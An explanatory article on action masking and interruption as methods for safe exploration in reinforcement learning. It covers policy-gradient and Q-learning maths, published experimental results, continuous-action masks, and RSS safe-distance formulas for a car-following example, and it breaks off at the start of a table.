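# Action masking for safe reinforcement learning: restricting and interrupting an agent that is still learning

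## Reinforcement learning, exploration and the danger of trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by acting and receiving a number, the reward, after each action. Nobody shows the agent the correct action. It tries different actions and, over many attempts, comes to prefer those that bring more reward. The approach has worked well in board games and video games, where losing does no harm. On a road or beside a person, some errors are too harmful to make even once. Safe exploration means trying out actions to learn without causing unacceptable harm.

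Action masking is one technique for safe exploration. Before each choice, a program works out which actions are safe in the current situation and sets the probability of all the others to zero. The list of permitted actions is called the action mask, and the actions on it form the safe action set. In a related technique, the agent chooses freely, and a person or a program then stops any dangerous action and substitutes a safe one.

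### A car that follows another

For example, an agent might be learning to drive a car behind another vehicle in a single lane. Every half second it picks one of three actions: accelerate, hold speed or brake. Its reward is the number of metres the car covers in that half second, so it earns 12.5 per step at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). Each practice run, called an episode, ends when the car reaches the end of the road or hits the leading vehicle.

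The state is the information the agent uses to choose an action, here the gap, the car's own speed and the speed of the leading vehicle. Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the rewards, a discount factor (explained below) and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state therefore has to include the leading vehicle's speed, because being twenty metres behind a vehicle that is pulling away differs from being twenty metres behind one that has nearly stopped. At the start the agent does not have the transition function, so it has no information on how fast a gap closes.

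What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the agent plans as if it had about 1/(1 − γ) steps to live. If each step lasts half a second, γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of twenty steps, or ten seconds. An event four seconds ahead then counts at 0.95⁸, about 66 per cent of its full weight. At γ = 0.5 it counts at only 0.4 per cent, so an agent driving a car has almost no reason to brake early.

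The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. For a car that cruises at 25 metres per second on an open road forever, holding speed has a Q-value of 12.5/(1 − 0.95) = 250.

Learning algorithms use these quantities in different ways. Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish value-based methods from policy search. A value-based method estimates Q-values and reads the policy off them, by taking the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning, the standard example, computes an error after every step:

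error = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here s′ is the state that followed, and the maximum is taken over the actions available there. The algorithm then shifts Q(s, a) by a fraction of the error. Policy search adjusts the policy directly. In policy-gradient methods, training changes the weights of the policy network so that actions which brought more return than expected become more probable. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how much the policy changes in one update. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) groups it with the actor-critic methods, in which a learned estimate of value guides the changes to the policy.

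PPO is also on-policy, which means it learns from experience that the most recent version of the policy collected. Q-learning is off-policy. Its error formula uses only the action and what followed from it, regardless of who or what selected the action, so it can learn from data collected by an older policy or a human driver. This difference matters once a teacher influences the car's actions.

### Why the penalty comes after the first crash

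An agent that always took the action with the highest current estimate would rarely discover that its estimate for another action was wrong, so designers add some randomness. Under the common ε-greedy rule, the agent acts at random with a small probability ε. At ε = 0.1, a car that makes 7,200 decisions an hour makes about 720 of them at random, and about 240 of those are "accelerate", regardless of the gap. PPO explores by sampling actions from its policy, and an untrained policy typically gives each of the three actions a similar probability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes most exploration methods as blind to risk. It gives the example of a helicopter learning to hover, which ε-greedy exploration may crash repeatedly.

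The natural remedy is a penalty, say −1,000 for a collision. Suppose the agent has so far driven only at comfortable gaps, and its network applies what it learned there to short gaps. Five metres behind a slower vehicle, it still estimates the value of accelerating at 250 and of braking at 240, so it accelerates and hits the vehicle. The penalty now enters the calculation for the first time. The collision ends the episode, so there is no future reward to add, and the error is −1,000 − 250 = −1,250. If the algorithm moves the estimate by a tenth of the error, the value of accelerating drops to 125 and braking becomes the better choice. One collision was enough to correct the agent in this state, but a larger penalty would not have prevented that collision, because the penalty cannot affect any estimate until it has appeared in an update.

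The agent will often need more than one collision to learn. A car that closes in fast may reach a point where all three actions end in a crash because of a mistake made a few seconds earlier. Q-learning passes the penalty back to the earlier state through the maximum in the error formula, and that maximum stays high until the estimates for all three actions have fallen. If the agent kept a separate entry for each state and action, this would take at least three collisions. A neural network changes its estimates for similar cases together and may need fewer. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if a change of course just beforehand can still avert it, and they note that driving has some catastrophes that are locally avoidable and some that are not.

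The argument applies beyond cars and Q-learning. Saunders and colleagues state that, without prior knowledge, any model-free agent (one that learns without a model to predict what its actions will do) avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one. García and Fernández reach the same conclusion by considering exploration. An agent that explores at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can label it undesirable, so in a high-risk environment only outside knowledge can keep it away from all such states.

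The agent can get such knowledge in several ways. It can learn from crashes in a simulator, which works well for car following to the extent that the simulated drivers behave like real ones. Saunders and colleagues doubt that anyone can simulate people accurately enough for many tasks, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. The agent can also start from recordings of a human driver, which makes its first policy far safer than a random one. However, any departure from the human's driving may be unsafe, and García and Fernández point out that later exploration leads into states that the recordings never covered.

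There is also evidence that agents repeat penalized errors after learning to avoid them. Saunders and colleagues trained agents on three Atari games and declared certain outcomes catastrophic, such as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. In the comparison condition, a person first blocked every catastrophic action, and then the agent was allowed to take such actions but received a penalty each time. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most reward the agent could get in an episode. (In Space Invaders, the algorithm cut every reward to +1 or −1, so a penalty of that size was impossible.) The rate of catastrophes fell but did not appear to be approaching zero in any of the games. For Pong, the researchers traced this to catastrophic forgetting. The network lost what it had learned about the error and had to repeat the error to relearn it. The networks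 were small and the catastrophes invented, so the results are probably a poor guide to how often today's driving agents would relapse, but the point about the first crash does not depend on experimental evidence.

### Two families of methods and three strengths of claim

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as covering tasks in which reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints matters during learning, use or both. They sort its methods into two families.

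One family of methods changes what the agent optimises. In an example by Heger, which García and Fernández reproduce, one policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and another 310 + 2γ, so ordinary reinforcement learning selects the first. In the worst case, however, the first yields only 44 + 2γ while the second still yields 310 + 2γ, so a worst-case criterion selects the second. Other criteria in this family subtract a measure of risk, such as variance, from the return, or maximise the return subject to a limit on some other quantity.

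The other family keeps the goal and changes how the agent explores. Some of these methods use a measure of risk to guide exploration. Others use outside knowledge, as a starting point, as demonstrations or as advice from a teacher during learning. The advice may be a single action, a sequence of actions, a reward or a set of actions from which the agent picks. A set of permitted actions is effectively an action mask, so masking belongs in this family. The two families overlap, since an agent with a different goal will also explore differently. But changing the goal does not help an agent avoid its first crash if it must estimate risk from its own experience.

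Methods also differ in the level of safety claimed for them. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) write a safety requirement as a function c that must not exceed zero, and define three levels of safety. For the car, c can be the safe distance minus the actual gap. The safe distance is the smallest gap from which the following car can still stop without a collision if the vehicle ahead brakes hard.

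A soft constraint only encourages c ≤ 0. The designer may add a penalty for violations, or limit the expected total of c over a trip, which can allow a brief violation if c is low enough during the rest of the trip. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that such methods do not alter the agent's actions during exploration. They aim for a policy that eventually satisfies the constraint. Their advantage is that they need no model of the car or the traffic.

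A probabilistic claim has the form Pr(c ≤ 0) ≥ p, and its strength depends on the period it covers. If the car keeps its distance with probability 0.999 at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing an hour of 7,200 steps without a violation is 0.999⁷²⁰⁰, which is less than one in a thousand. Real steps are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but a per-step probability can make a system seem much safer than it is. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter formulation, which requires the system to stay within the safe states over the whole period with probability at least 1 − δ. If the steps were independent, keeping δ at one per cent for that hour would require a failure rate of no more than about 1.4 in a million per step.

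A hard guarantee requires c ≤ 0 at every step, including the first step of training. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reserves the term "provably safe" for methods that offer this guarantee. These methods need a model that covers everything safety-relevant that the real system might do, so they do not apply where no such model is available. In practice the guarantee often excludes collisions that other road users cause and the agent could not have avoided. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a collision in driving, and soft constraints for exploration in simulation.

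Masking has no fixed place on this scale. It guarantees that the agent picks only from the allowed actions, but whether those actions are all safe depends on how the mask was computed. A mask based on a proof of safety can support a hard guarantee, while a mask from a classifier that is right 99 per cent of the time cannot.

### Restricting the choice and overriding it

Suppose the gap has shrunk until only braking is safe, and the policy would accelerate with probability 0.6, hold speed with 0.3 and brake with 0.1. A mask removes the first two options before the agent chooses, so it brakes. With an interruption, the agent chooses from all three. Nine times in ten it picks an unsafe action, and a teacher stops that action and brakes instead. The car brakes either way, which is probably why people so often treat the two as one method. They give a learning algorithm different data, though,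 because with a mask the agent chose the action that was executed, and with an interruption it usually chose a different one.

Krasowski and colleagues also distinguish masking, which they call "preemptive", from two ways of altering an action that the agent has already proposed. Action replacement executes a safe action instead, which may be unrelated to the original. Action projection executes the safe action closest to the original, which requires a measure of distance between actions. Many papers use the term "shield" for a component between agent and environment that lets through only actions it classifies as safe. In one shield that Krasowski and colleagues describe, the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. This resembles masking, but they classify it as replacement because the shield checks the actions after the agent has produced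 its output.

Masking also requires judging the safety of every available action before each choice, or at least enough of them to leave the agent something to learn from, while interrupting requires judging only one action and having a safe substitute for it. In driving, the substitute is usually full braking, which is also the fallback when no action can be shown to be safe.

The teacher, meaning whatever restricts or overrides the learner, can be a human overseer, a trained program or a hand-written rule. A human can recognise dangers that nobody thought to write down but cannot watch for long. Saunders and colleagues mention 100 million steps as out of reach for a human overseer, and at two decisions a second that would take more than a year and a half of continuous driving. Their trained program, the Blocker, is a classifier that learns from the overseer's decisions and then takes over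 the blocking. They mention hand-written rules only in a footnote, saying that these do not scale to complex domains where accidents are diverse. That objection does not apply to following one vehicle in one lane, where the accident to avoid is always the same and whether it threatens depends mainly on the gap, the two speeds and how hard each vehicle can brake.

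## How a mask changes the agent's choice and what it learns

The car's policy network takes in the gap and the two speeds and puts out one number per action, called a score or logit. A score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of them all:

π(a|s) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_b), summed over all actions b

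Here z_a is the score of action a in state s. Suppose the scores for accelerating, holding speed and braking are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the agent accelerates with probability 0.665, holds speed with probability 0.245 and brakes with probability 0.090.

The mask acts on the scores before the softmax. A program replaces the score of each forbidden action with a very large negative number, for which Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give minus 100 million as an example. The exponential of that number is so small that a computer stores it as zero. For a permitted action, the masked policy is therefore

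π′(a|s) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_b), summed over the permitted actions b only

and for any other action it is zero. With accelerating masked, the sum shrinks to 3.72, and the agent holds speed with probability 0.731 and brakes with 0.269. Krasowski and colleagues write the same policy as the original probabilities divided by the total probability of the permitted actions, here 0.335. Holding speed was 2.72 times as likely as braking before the mask and still is. The mask keeps the car from accelerating, but it does not make braking any more likely relative to holding speed.

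If braking is the only permitted action, its probability is 1 whatever its score, because the softmax sum contains only its own exponential. If a faulty mask forbids all three actions, their replacement scores are equal, so the softmax gives each action, including accelerating, a probability of one third. Designers therefore must permit at least one action in every state, usually the fallback action.

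### The gradient of a masked choice

A policy-gradient update pushes each action's score up or down by the product of two factors. The first is the advantage, which is how much the return exceeded what the agent expected in that state. The second is the derivative of the log of the chosen action's probability with respect to that score. In a softmax policy, this derivative is 1 − π for the chosen action's score and −π for each other action's score, where π is that action's own probability. For an advantage of 1, the pushes are as follows:

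| | Accelerate | Hold speed | Brake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mask: probability | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| No mask: push after holding speed | −0.665 | +0.755 | −0.090 |
| Accelerating masked: probability | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Accelerating masked: push after holding speed | 0 | +0.269 | −0.269 |
| Only braking permitted: probability | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only braking permitted: push after braking | 0 | 0 | 0 |

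The last row shows that a forced brake gives the policy no gradient. The agent had no choice, so the outcome doesn't show whether another action would have been better. The step still updates the value estimate. If the estimated return from that gap and those speeds was 200 and the car went on to earn 180, the estimate moves down. The lower value then counts against whatever the agent did a second or two earlier, when it still had a choice.

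Updates also don't directly change a masked action's score. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) describes how a permitted action loses score when it turns out worse than expected, while forbidden actions get no such reduction. If holding speed goes badly, its score drops below 1 and the score for accelerating stays near 2, even though accelerating would have been worse. A masked action's score therefore doesn't indicate how dangerous the action is. The score can still shift indirectly because all actions share the network's earlier layers, so an update that raises the score for holding speed can also change the score for accelerating.

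Game-playing agents used masks before anyone had published a justification for them. Huang and Ontañón showed that the update computed with a mask is the true policy gradient of the masked policy. The policy gradient theorem, on which methods like PPO rest, requires action probabilities to be a differentiable function of the network's weights. This requirement gave reason to doubt masking, because a mask comes from outside the network. In a given state, however, the mask either leaves an action's score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked probabilities remain a differentiable function of the weights.

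The argument applies whatever the reason for forbidding an action, so it covers dangerous actions as well as illegal moves in a game. But it only establishes that the updates improve the masked policy, so we can't infer from it how the same network would act without the mask.

It also assumes that the algorithm uses the masked probabilities both to pick the action and to compute the update. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) stresses that the mask affects learning through this adjusted gradient as well as filtering the agent's choices. PPO goes over each batch of experience several times, so in practice the program has to store the mask along with the state and the action. Huang and Ontañón call it "naive" masking when a program samples from the masked probabilities but updates with the unmasked ones. In the table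 above, that would mean using the second row after a choice made under the third, which would lower the score for accelerating in a state where the agent could not have tried it.

### Masks against penalties

Huang and Ontañón tested masking in µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent had up to 200 steps to harvest resources and earned one point for each load it collected and one for each load it brought back to base. For each command, the agent chose which unit would carry it out by selecting the unit's square on the map. Usually only two units, the base and one worker, could take commands, so larger maps meant more invalid choices.

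The researchers trained PPO agents for 500,000 steps on maps of four sizes, with four random seeds per condition. Some agents had a mask that limited their choice of unit and attack target. Others had no mask and received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action. The table gives average returns at the end of training. For the agents trained without a mask, it includes only the best of the four penalties on each map. The last column gives returns for agents that trained with the mask and then played without it.

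| Map | Chance of naming a usable unit at random | Best penalty | Mask | Mask removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4×4 | 12.5% | 40.00 | 40.00 | 33.53 |
| 10×10 | 2% | 0.50 | 40.00 | 25.93 |
| 16×16 | 0.8% | 1.00 | 40.00 | 17.32 |
| 24×24 | 0.35% | 0.50 | 40.00 | 17.37 |

On the smallest map, agents trained with a well-chosen penalty eventually did as well as masked agents, but they took 14.32 per cent of the training steps to solve the task, compared with 8.67 per cent for masked agents. On the other maps no penalty worked. The masked agents found their first reward within 0.08 per cent of training on every map and solved the largest map in 18.38 per cent. The size of the penalty was also hard to get right. With a penalty of 1, agents on the two smaller maps ended up giving no commands to invalid units and harvesting nothing, apparently because they had learned that it was safest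 not to try.

*Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) attributes the weakness of penalties to their mixing two kinds of information. Whether an action is permitted is fixed, so one attempt can settle it, while rewards are noisy and need many samples. A penalty combines the two, so the agent learns which actions are permitted as slowly as it learns the rewards. Learning the mask by trial also loses a lot of reward, even when the feedback is perfect. In a setting where an invalid action ends the episode, the paper proves that on the hardest tasks any algorithm must lose, on average, at least a quarter of the full reward of d − 1 episodes, where d is the number of features that determine validity. Learning this way is unacceptable if an invalid action means a crash.

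The µRTS results are strong evidence about efficiency but weaker evidence about safety, because an invalid command in this game only wastes a step. An unmasked car that accelerated into short gaps would learn from each collision, and it chooses among three actions rather than hundreds. A penalty would probably work much better for the car than on a 24×24 map, but the car would still collide while learning.

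The naive agents scored surprisingly well, with 59.61 on the smallest map, where they learned to cross to the other side for more resources, and 38.50 on the largest. But their policies changed far more between updates than those of any other group, and they needed 11.74 per cent of training to solve the task on the smallest map and 49.14 per cent on the largest. Huang and Ontañón expect this instability to hurt performance on harder tasks.

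The agents that lost their mask kept between 43 and 84 per cent of their return, which the researchers count as useful behaviour. On the three larger maps, they did far better than any agent trained with penalties. However, on the 24×24 map they tried to command an invalid unit about 150 times per episode. A harvester can still collect some resources despite 150 useless attempts, but a single forbidden acceleration may cause a car to crash.

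### Valid actions that disappear without a mask

Unmasked training can go wrong when the action space is large, and also because a network uses the same weights in every state. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the second problem. Suppose the car begins its training in dense traffic, without a mask, and receives a penalty each time it accelerates into a short gap. The updates lower the score for accelerating at short gaps, but also on an open road that the agent has not yet reached, where accelerating would be right. By the time the car gets there, it hardly ever tries to accelerate.

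Zabounidis and colleagues prove a bound on this effect for policies whose scores are linear in a fixed set of features. They take an action that is invalid in all the states visited so far but valid in some new state s*. If the policy starts out uniform over n actions, then after T updates

π_T(a|s*) ≤ exp(−K_T) / n

where K_T is the sum of the downward pushes that reach s* through the shared features. The bound holds under two conditions. In every visited state the invalid action must be worse than the best valid one, and the features of s* must overlap with those of the visited states where the pushes occur. Many training programs add a bonus for randomness, the entropy bonus, which puts a floor under the probability. The guaranteed floor is of little use, though. With a maximum reward of 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.99 and a bonus weight of 0.01, it comes to e to the power of −10,000.

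The experiments used games in which a few essential actions are rarely valid. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the player can descend only while standing on a staircase. The unmasked agent's probability of descending when on a staircase fell from 1/43 (about 0.023) to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. For masked agents, the probability stayed between about 0.5 and 1. A mask prevents the drop because it keeps training from adjusting the action's score in states where the action is invalid.

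The unmasked agents eventually recovered, so their final results suffered much less than these figures suggest. With the largest of three network types, they reached a final return of 43.9 in Craftax, against 45.6 with a mask. In Craftax-Classic, a simpler version, the same network did slightly better without the mask (19.2 against 18.9). Suppression mainly lengthens training, which is a serious problem for a car that learns on real roads but tolerable in a simulator that needs little compute.

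Removing the mask after training had a far larger effect than in µRTS. In Craftax, returns for all three network types fell from between 30.4 and 45.6 to −0.9. In a MiniHack corridor, a small dungeon task, they fell from about 1 to between 0.1 and 0.3. The researchers traced this to the network's internal features, which were almost the same in states where an action was valid and states where it was not, with a correlation of about 0.8 or higher, because the masked agent never had to tell the two apart. The same could easily happen to the car. Its network receives the gap as an input, but under a mask no update links a short gap to a low score for accelerating.

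Their remedy is to train the network to predict the mask as a side task, so that after training the agent can use its own predicted mask where the true one is unavailable. When prediction errors were weighted by how much they would change the policy, the agent scored 43.2 in Craftax with predicted masks. Zabounidis and colleagues report a 2 per cent drop from doing without the true mask, but their baseline is an agent trained without masks, which scored 43.9. The agent trained to predict masks scored 48.8 when given the true ones, so the drop is closer to 11 per cent. The predictions were about 99 per cent accurate, which is good enough for a game but not for deciding whether a car may accelerate. A designer who trains a car with a mask should plan to keep using the true mask once the car is on the road.

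### The maximum in Q-learning

PPO's value estimate automatically accounts for the mask because it comes from returns the masked agent received. In Q-learning, however, the maximum in the update can still pick an action the agent will never be allowed to take.

Suppose the car has just earned a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the next state has a short gap. In that state, the agent's value estimates are 10 for accelerating, 6 for holding speed and 4 for braking. The mask forbids accelerating there, and the agent has never tried it. The target for the previous action is 1 + 0.9 · 10 = 10 if the maximum covers all actions, and 1 + 0.9 · 6 = 6.4 if it covers only the permitted ones. The second target is right because the agent can only hold speed or brake in the next state.

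An unmasked agent would sooner or later accelerate, crash and correct the estimate. Under a mask this never happens, so the 10 stays in the table indefinitely, unless updates to similar states happen to change it. Meanwhile it makes the short gap look attractive. The agent learns to close up on the leading vehicle for the sake of an acceleration that the mask will then refuse. Krasowski and colleagues accordingly restrict the maximum to the safe action set of the next state:

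target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over the permitted actions a′ in s′

*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) shows that the error persists even when every estimate is accurate. In its example, the agent first chooses between two paths. The upper path later splits into an unsafe branch worth 3 and a safe branch worth 1, while the lower path is safe throughout and worth 2. Ordinary Q-learning values the upper path at 3 and takes it. A mask applied only when the agent acts keeps it safe, but the agent still takes the upper path and, with the unsafe branch blocked, gets only 1. If the mask is also applied in the update, the agent values the upper path at 1, so it takes the lower path and gets 2.

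In an extended version of this task, they also compared masked updates with ordinary Q-learning that gave an infinitely negative reward for entering an unsafe state. The masked version needed 25 per cent fewer samples to find the best safe policy with one distracting branch, and up to 90 per cent fewer with ten. The researchers designed these toy problems to contain tempting unsafe branches, so the savings may well be smaller elsewhere. Kalweit and colleagues also prove that policy iteration, a related method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, converges to the best deterministic safe policy when it uses the constraint in this way.

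Reboul and colleagues point out that the classical theory of Markov decision processes already allows the set of actions to vary from state to state, though this makes the notation clumsier. The masked task is a decision process of this kind, and the target with the restricted maximum is its ordinary Q-learning target. The practical difficulty is computing the mask. Deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate Q-values, learn from random batches of stored experience, and the program needs the safe action set for the next state of every item in a batch. This takes little computation for three actions and one leading vehicle. When a safety check requires a long simulation, as Reboul and colleagues describe for building design, the mask can take up most of the computation.

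One way to avoid listing the permitted actions is to start from a policy that already behaves safely. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) draws the next actions from such a policy and computes the target from their Q-values alone, with a smoothed maximum:

target = r + γλ · ln(average of exp(Q(s′, a′)/λ))

If the safe policy holds speed and brakes equally often and λ is 1, the values 6 and 4 give a target of 5.89. A smaller λ moves the target towards 6.4. The calculation leaves out the value of 10 for accelerating, which is untried, because the safe policy would never accelerate there. For continuous actions, the method adds a little random noise to the safe policy's action, so some sampled actions may fall just outside the safe range.

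### Continuous actions

Real cars do not choose between three actions. They can brake or accelerate by any amount within a range, say from −8 to 2 metres per second squared, and a list of permitted actions would be infinitely long. Suppose that in the current state only accelerations from −8 to 0 are safe. Krasowski and colleagues propose to squeeze the full range into the safe one:

ã = (a − min A) · (max A_safe − min A_safe) / (max A − min A) + min A_safe

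Here A is the full range, A_safe is the safe range, a is the network's output and ã is the acceleration that the car executes. The factor is 8/10, so an output of 2 becomes 0 and an output of −8 stays at −8. An output of −3 becomes 5 · 0.8 − 8 = −4. Unlike a discrete mask, this mapping changes actions that were already safe. The same output produces different accelerations in different states, so the agent has to learn how its outputs translate into accelerations as the safe range changes.

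Krasowski and colleagues state the method for ranges with the same centre, but the car's ranges have centres at −3 and −4. In one dimension, the formula still puts every action inside the safe range. If the car's ranges had to share a centre, its safe range could extend only from −6 to 0, and it would lose its hardest braking, which matters most in an emergency. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement can make an agent overly cautious.

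With rescaling, the algorithm can record either the action the network proposed, here −3, or the one the car executed, −4. Under a discrete mask the two are the same. Krasowski and colleagues warn that recording −4 makes learning inconsistent, because the policy's probabilities refer to the network's output. Rescaling also changes how a forced brake affects learning. If only −8 is safe, every output becomes −8, but the network still samples different outputs, and each one produces a gradient. These gradients average out to zero because the outcome does not depend on the output, but each one adds some noise.

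*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) proposes three masks that extend continuous masking to convex safe sets, meaning sets without dents or gaps. The extension matters when an agent controls several quantities at once, as a quadrotor does with its motors, because the safe amount of one often depends on the others.

The ray mask shrinks distances along the line from the centre of the safe set through the proposed action, so that the edge of the full range maps to the edge of the safe range. For the car, the centre is −4. Above the centre, the full range extends 6 units and the safe range 4, so an output of −3, one unit above the centre, becomes −4 + 4/6 = −3.33. Below it, both ranges end at −8, so outputs below −4, which mean harder braking, don't change. The policy gradient keeps its usual form because the shrinking doesn't depend on the network's weights.

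The generator mask describes the safe set by a centre and a set of direction vectors, called generators. The network outputs a factor between −1 and 1 for each generator, and the action is the centre plus the sum of the scaled generators. The car needs only one generator, so its action is −4 + 4β, where β is the factor. The middle of the network's range now gives −4, as it does under linear rescaling, instead of the −3 it gives without a mask. If there are as many generators as action dimensions and the generators are independent, the gradient again keeps its usual form. With more generators than dimensions, different outputs can lead to the same action and the gradient needs a correction, which Stolz and colleagues derive for normally distributed policies.

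The distributional mask most resembles the discrete one. It cuts off the part of the policy's probability distribution outside the safe set and scales up the rest. If the car's policy is a normal distribution with mean −3 and standard deviation 2, about 92.7 per cent of it lies between −8 and 0, so the mask divides the density there by 0.927. An action of −3 remains −3. The correct gradient has an extra term for how this 0.927 changes with the weights. Stolz and colleagues could not compute that term for general safe sets and left it out, which amounts to naive masking for continuous actions. They suspect that the resulting bias explains why this mask converged somewhat less well.

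They tested the masks with PPO on four tasks, with ten random seeds each. In Seeker, a point has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. In the two quadrotor tasks, the agent has to stabilise a drone. Walker2D is a simulated walking robot with a limit on its total power, and the episode ends when the agent exceeds it. The table gives average returns after training.

| Task | No mask | Ray | Generator | Distributional |
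| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seeker | −71.03 | −20.45 | 18.60 | −13.66 |
| 2D quadrotor | −0.80 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| 3D quadrotor | −1.00 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Walker2D | 1.19 | 1,941.82 | 1,443.62 | not tested |

Every mask beat unmasked training, but no mask was best on every task. The differences between masks on the quadrotor tasks are small, and on the walking robot the standard deviations are 993 for the ray mask and 703 for the generator mask, so the ranking there is uncertain. The unmasked result on the walking robot is also weaker evidence for masking than it appears, because more than 92 per cent of possible actions exceed the power limit and the episodes kept ending almost at once. Without the limit, ordinary PPO reached 2,177.57, slightly more than the ray mask, but only 0.05 per cent of its actions would have stayed within the limit.

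Training also took longer with masks. On Seeker, it took under three minutes without a mask and between 42 and 97 minutes with one, mostly because the program had to compute a safe set at every step. On the walking robot, where the set never changes, the generator mask took 1.6 times as long as unmasked training. The distributional mask would have taken about 170 times as long, so the researchers did not test it there. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (2025) addresses this weakness with more accurate estimates of the cut-off distribution and a faster way to sample from it. These changes improved results significantly on three benchmarks and made the approach usable with SAC, a popular off-policy algorithm.

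All three masks need the safe actions to form a single convex set. This holds for a car in one lane, where the safe accelerations form an interval from full braking up to some limit. It fails when a car can steer left or right around an obstacle but must not go straight, because the safe steering angles then form two separate ranges.

The masks also assume that the boundary of the safe set is known. *CAMEL* (2025) starts from weaker knowledge, a large language model's rough suggestion of a sensible action. It limits the agent to a band around the suggestion, but only at randomly chosen times, so that the agent also learns to act without the limit. This could reduce the dependence on the mask that ruined the Craftax agents. However, the method is suitable only where actions outside the band are worse but not dangerous. A car trained this way would sometimes have nothing to stop it from accelerating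 into the vehicle ahead during training.

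## When a mask forces a car to brake behind the vehicle ahead

When a car follows another vehicle in one lane, a program can compute the safe action set from stopping distances. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents the best-known form of this calculation as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules developed at Mobileye.

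They wanted a formula because test drives provide too little evidence of safety. By their estimate, it would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show that a car causes at most one fatality per billion hours, and any change to the planning software would require starting again. A learning agent changes its policy with every update, so each policy would be replaced before the test drives were finished. The safe distance depends only on the vehicles' motion, so a program can use the same formula throughout training.

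### The safe distance

A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2b) metres. Now suppose the leading vehicle brakes as hard as it can. The following car needs a moment to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates throughout that moment. Then it brakes until it stops. The safe distance is everything the following car covers minus what the leading vehicle covers:

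d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f))

The symbols are:

- v_r and v_f: the speeds of the following car and the leading vehicle (r for rear, f for front)
- ρ: the response time, from the moment the leading vehicle starts to brake until the following car does
- a: the following car's greatest acceleration during the response time
- b_r: the following car's assured braking, the deceleration it will at least reach after responding
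- b_f: the hardest braking to expect from the leading vehicle

The first two terms give the distance the following car covers during the response time. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then, and the last is the leading vehicle's stopping distance. If the leading vehicle is much faster, the sum is negative. The maximum then sets the safe distance to zero, and the only requirement is that the vehicles are not already touching.

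The formula compares only the positions where the two vehicles stop, but it also rules out an earlier collision because b_r is smaller than b_f. The leading vehicle slows down while the following car is still responding, and it slows down faster once both are braking. The gap may therefore grow while the following car is slower, but once the two speeds are equal, the following car is faster until it stops, and the gap only shrinks. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both vehicles have stopped.

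This argument would fail if the following car had the better brakes. Take a car at 30 metres per second that brakes at 8 m/s², 5 metres behind a vehicle at 25 metres per second that brakes at 6 m/s². The car hits the vehicle ahead after about 1.4 seconds, even though their stopping distances, 56.3 and 52.1 metres, differ by only 4.2 metres. They collide because the car would have to close in by 6.25 metres before the two speeds became equal. For this reason, the proof of the formula in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) calls the assumption that b_r is smaller than b_f "crucial".

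### From the formula to a mask

In the worked example, the following car drives at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the leading vehicle at 25 m/s. Each step again lasts half a second. The following car accelerates at 2 m/s², and its assured braking is 6 m/s². The leading vehicle brakes at up to 8 m/s², so it can stop in as little as 39.1 metres.

Before each choice, a program checks whether the car could still stop in time if it took a given action for one step and then braked. The step serves as the response time, because if the vehicle ahead brakes just after the agent has chosen, the agent cannot react until its next choice. The program can use the acceleration from the action it is checking, so it does not need a worst-case value for the car's own acceleration.

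| Action for one step | Distance in that step | Speed afterwards | Distance to stop from there | Gap needed |
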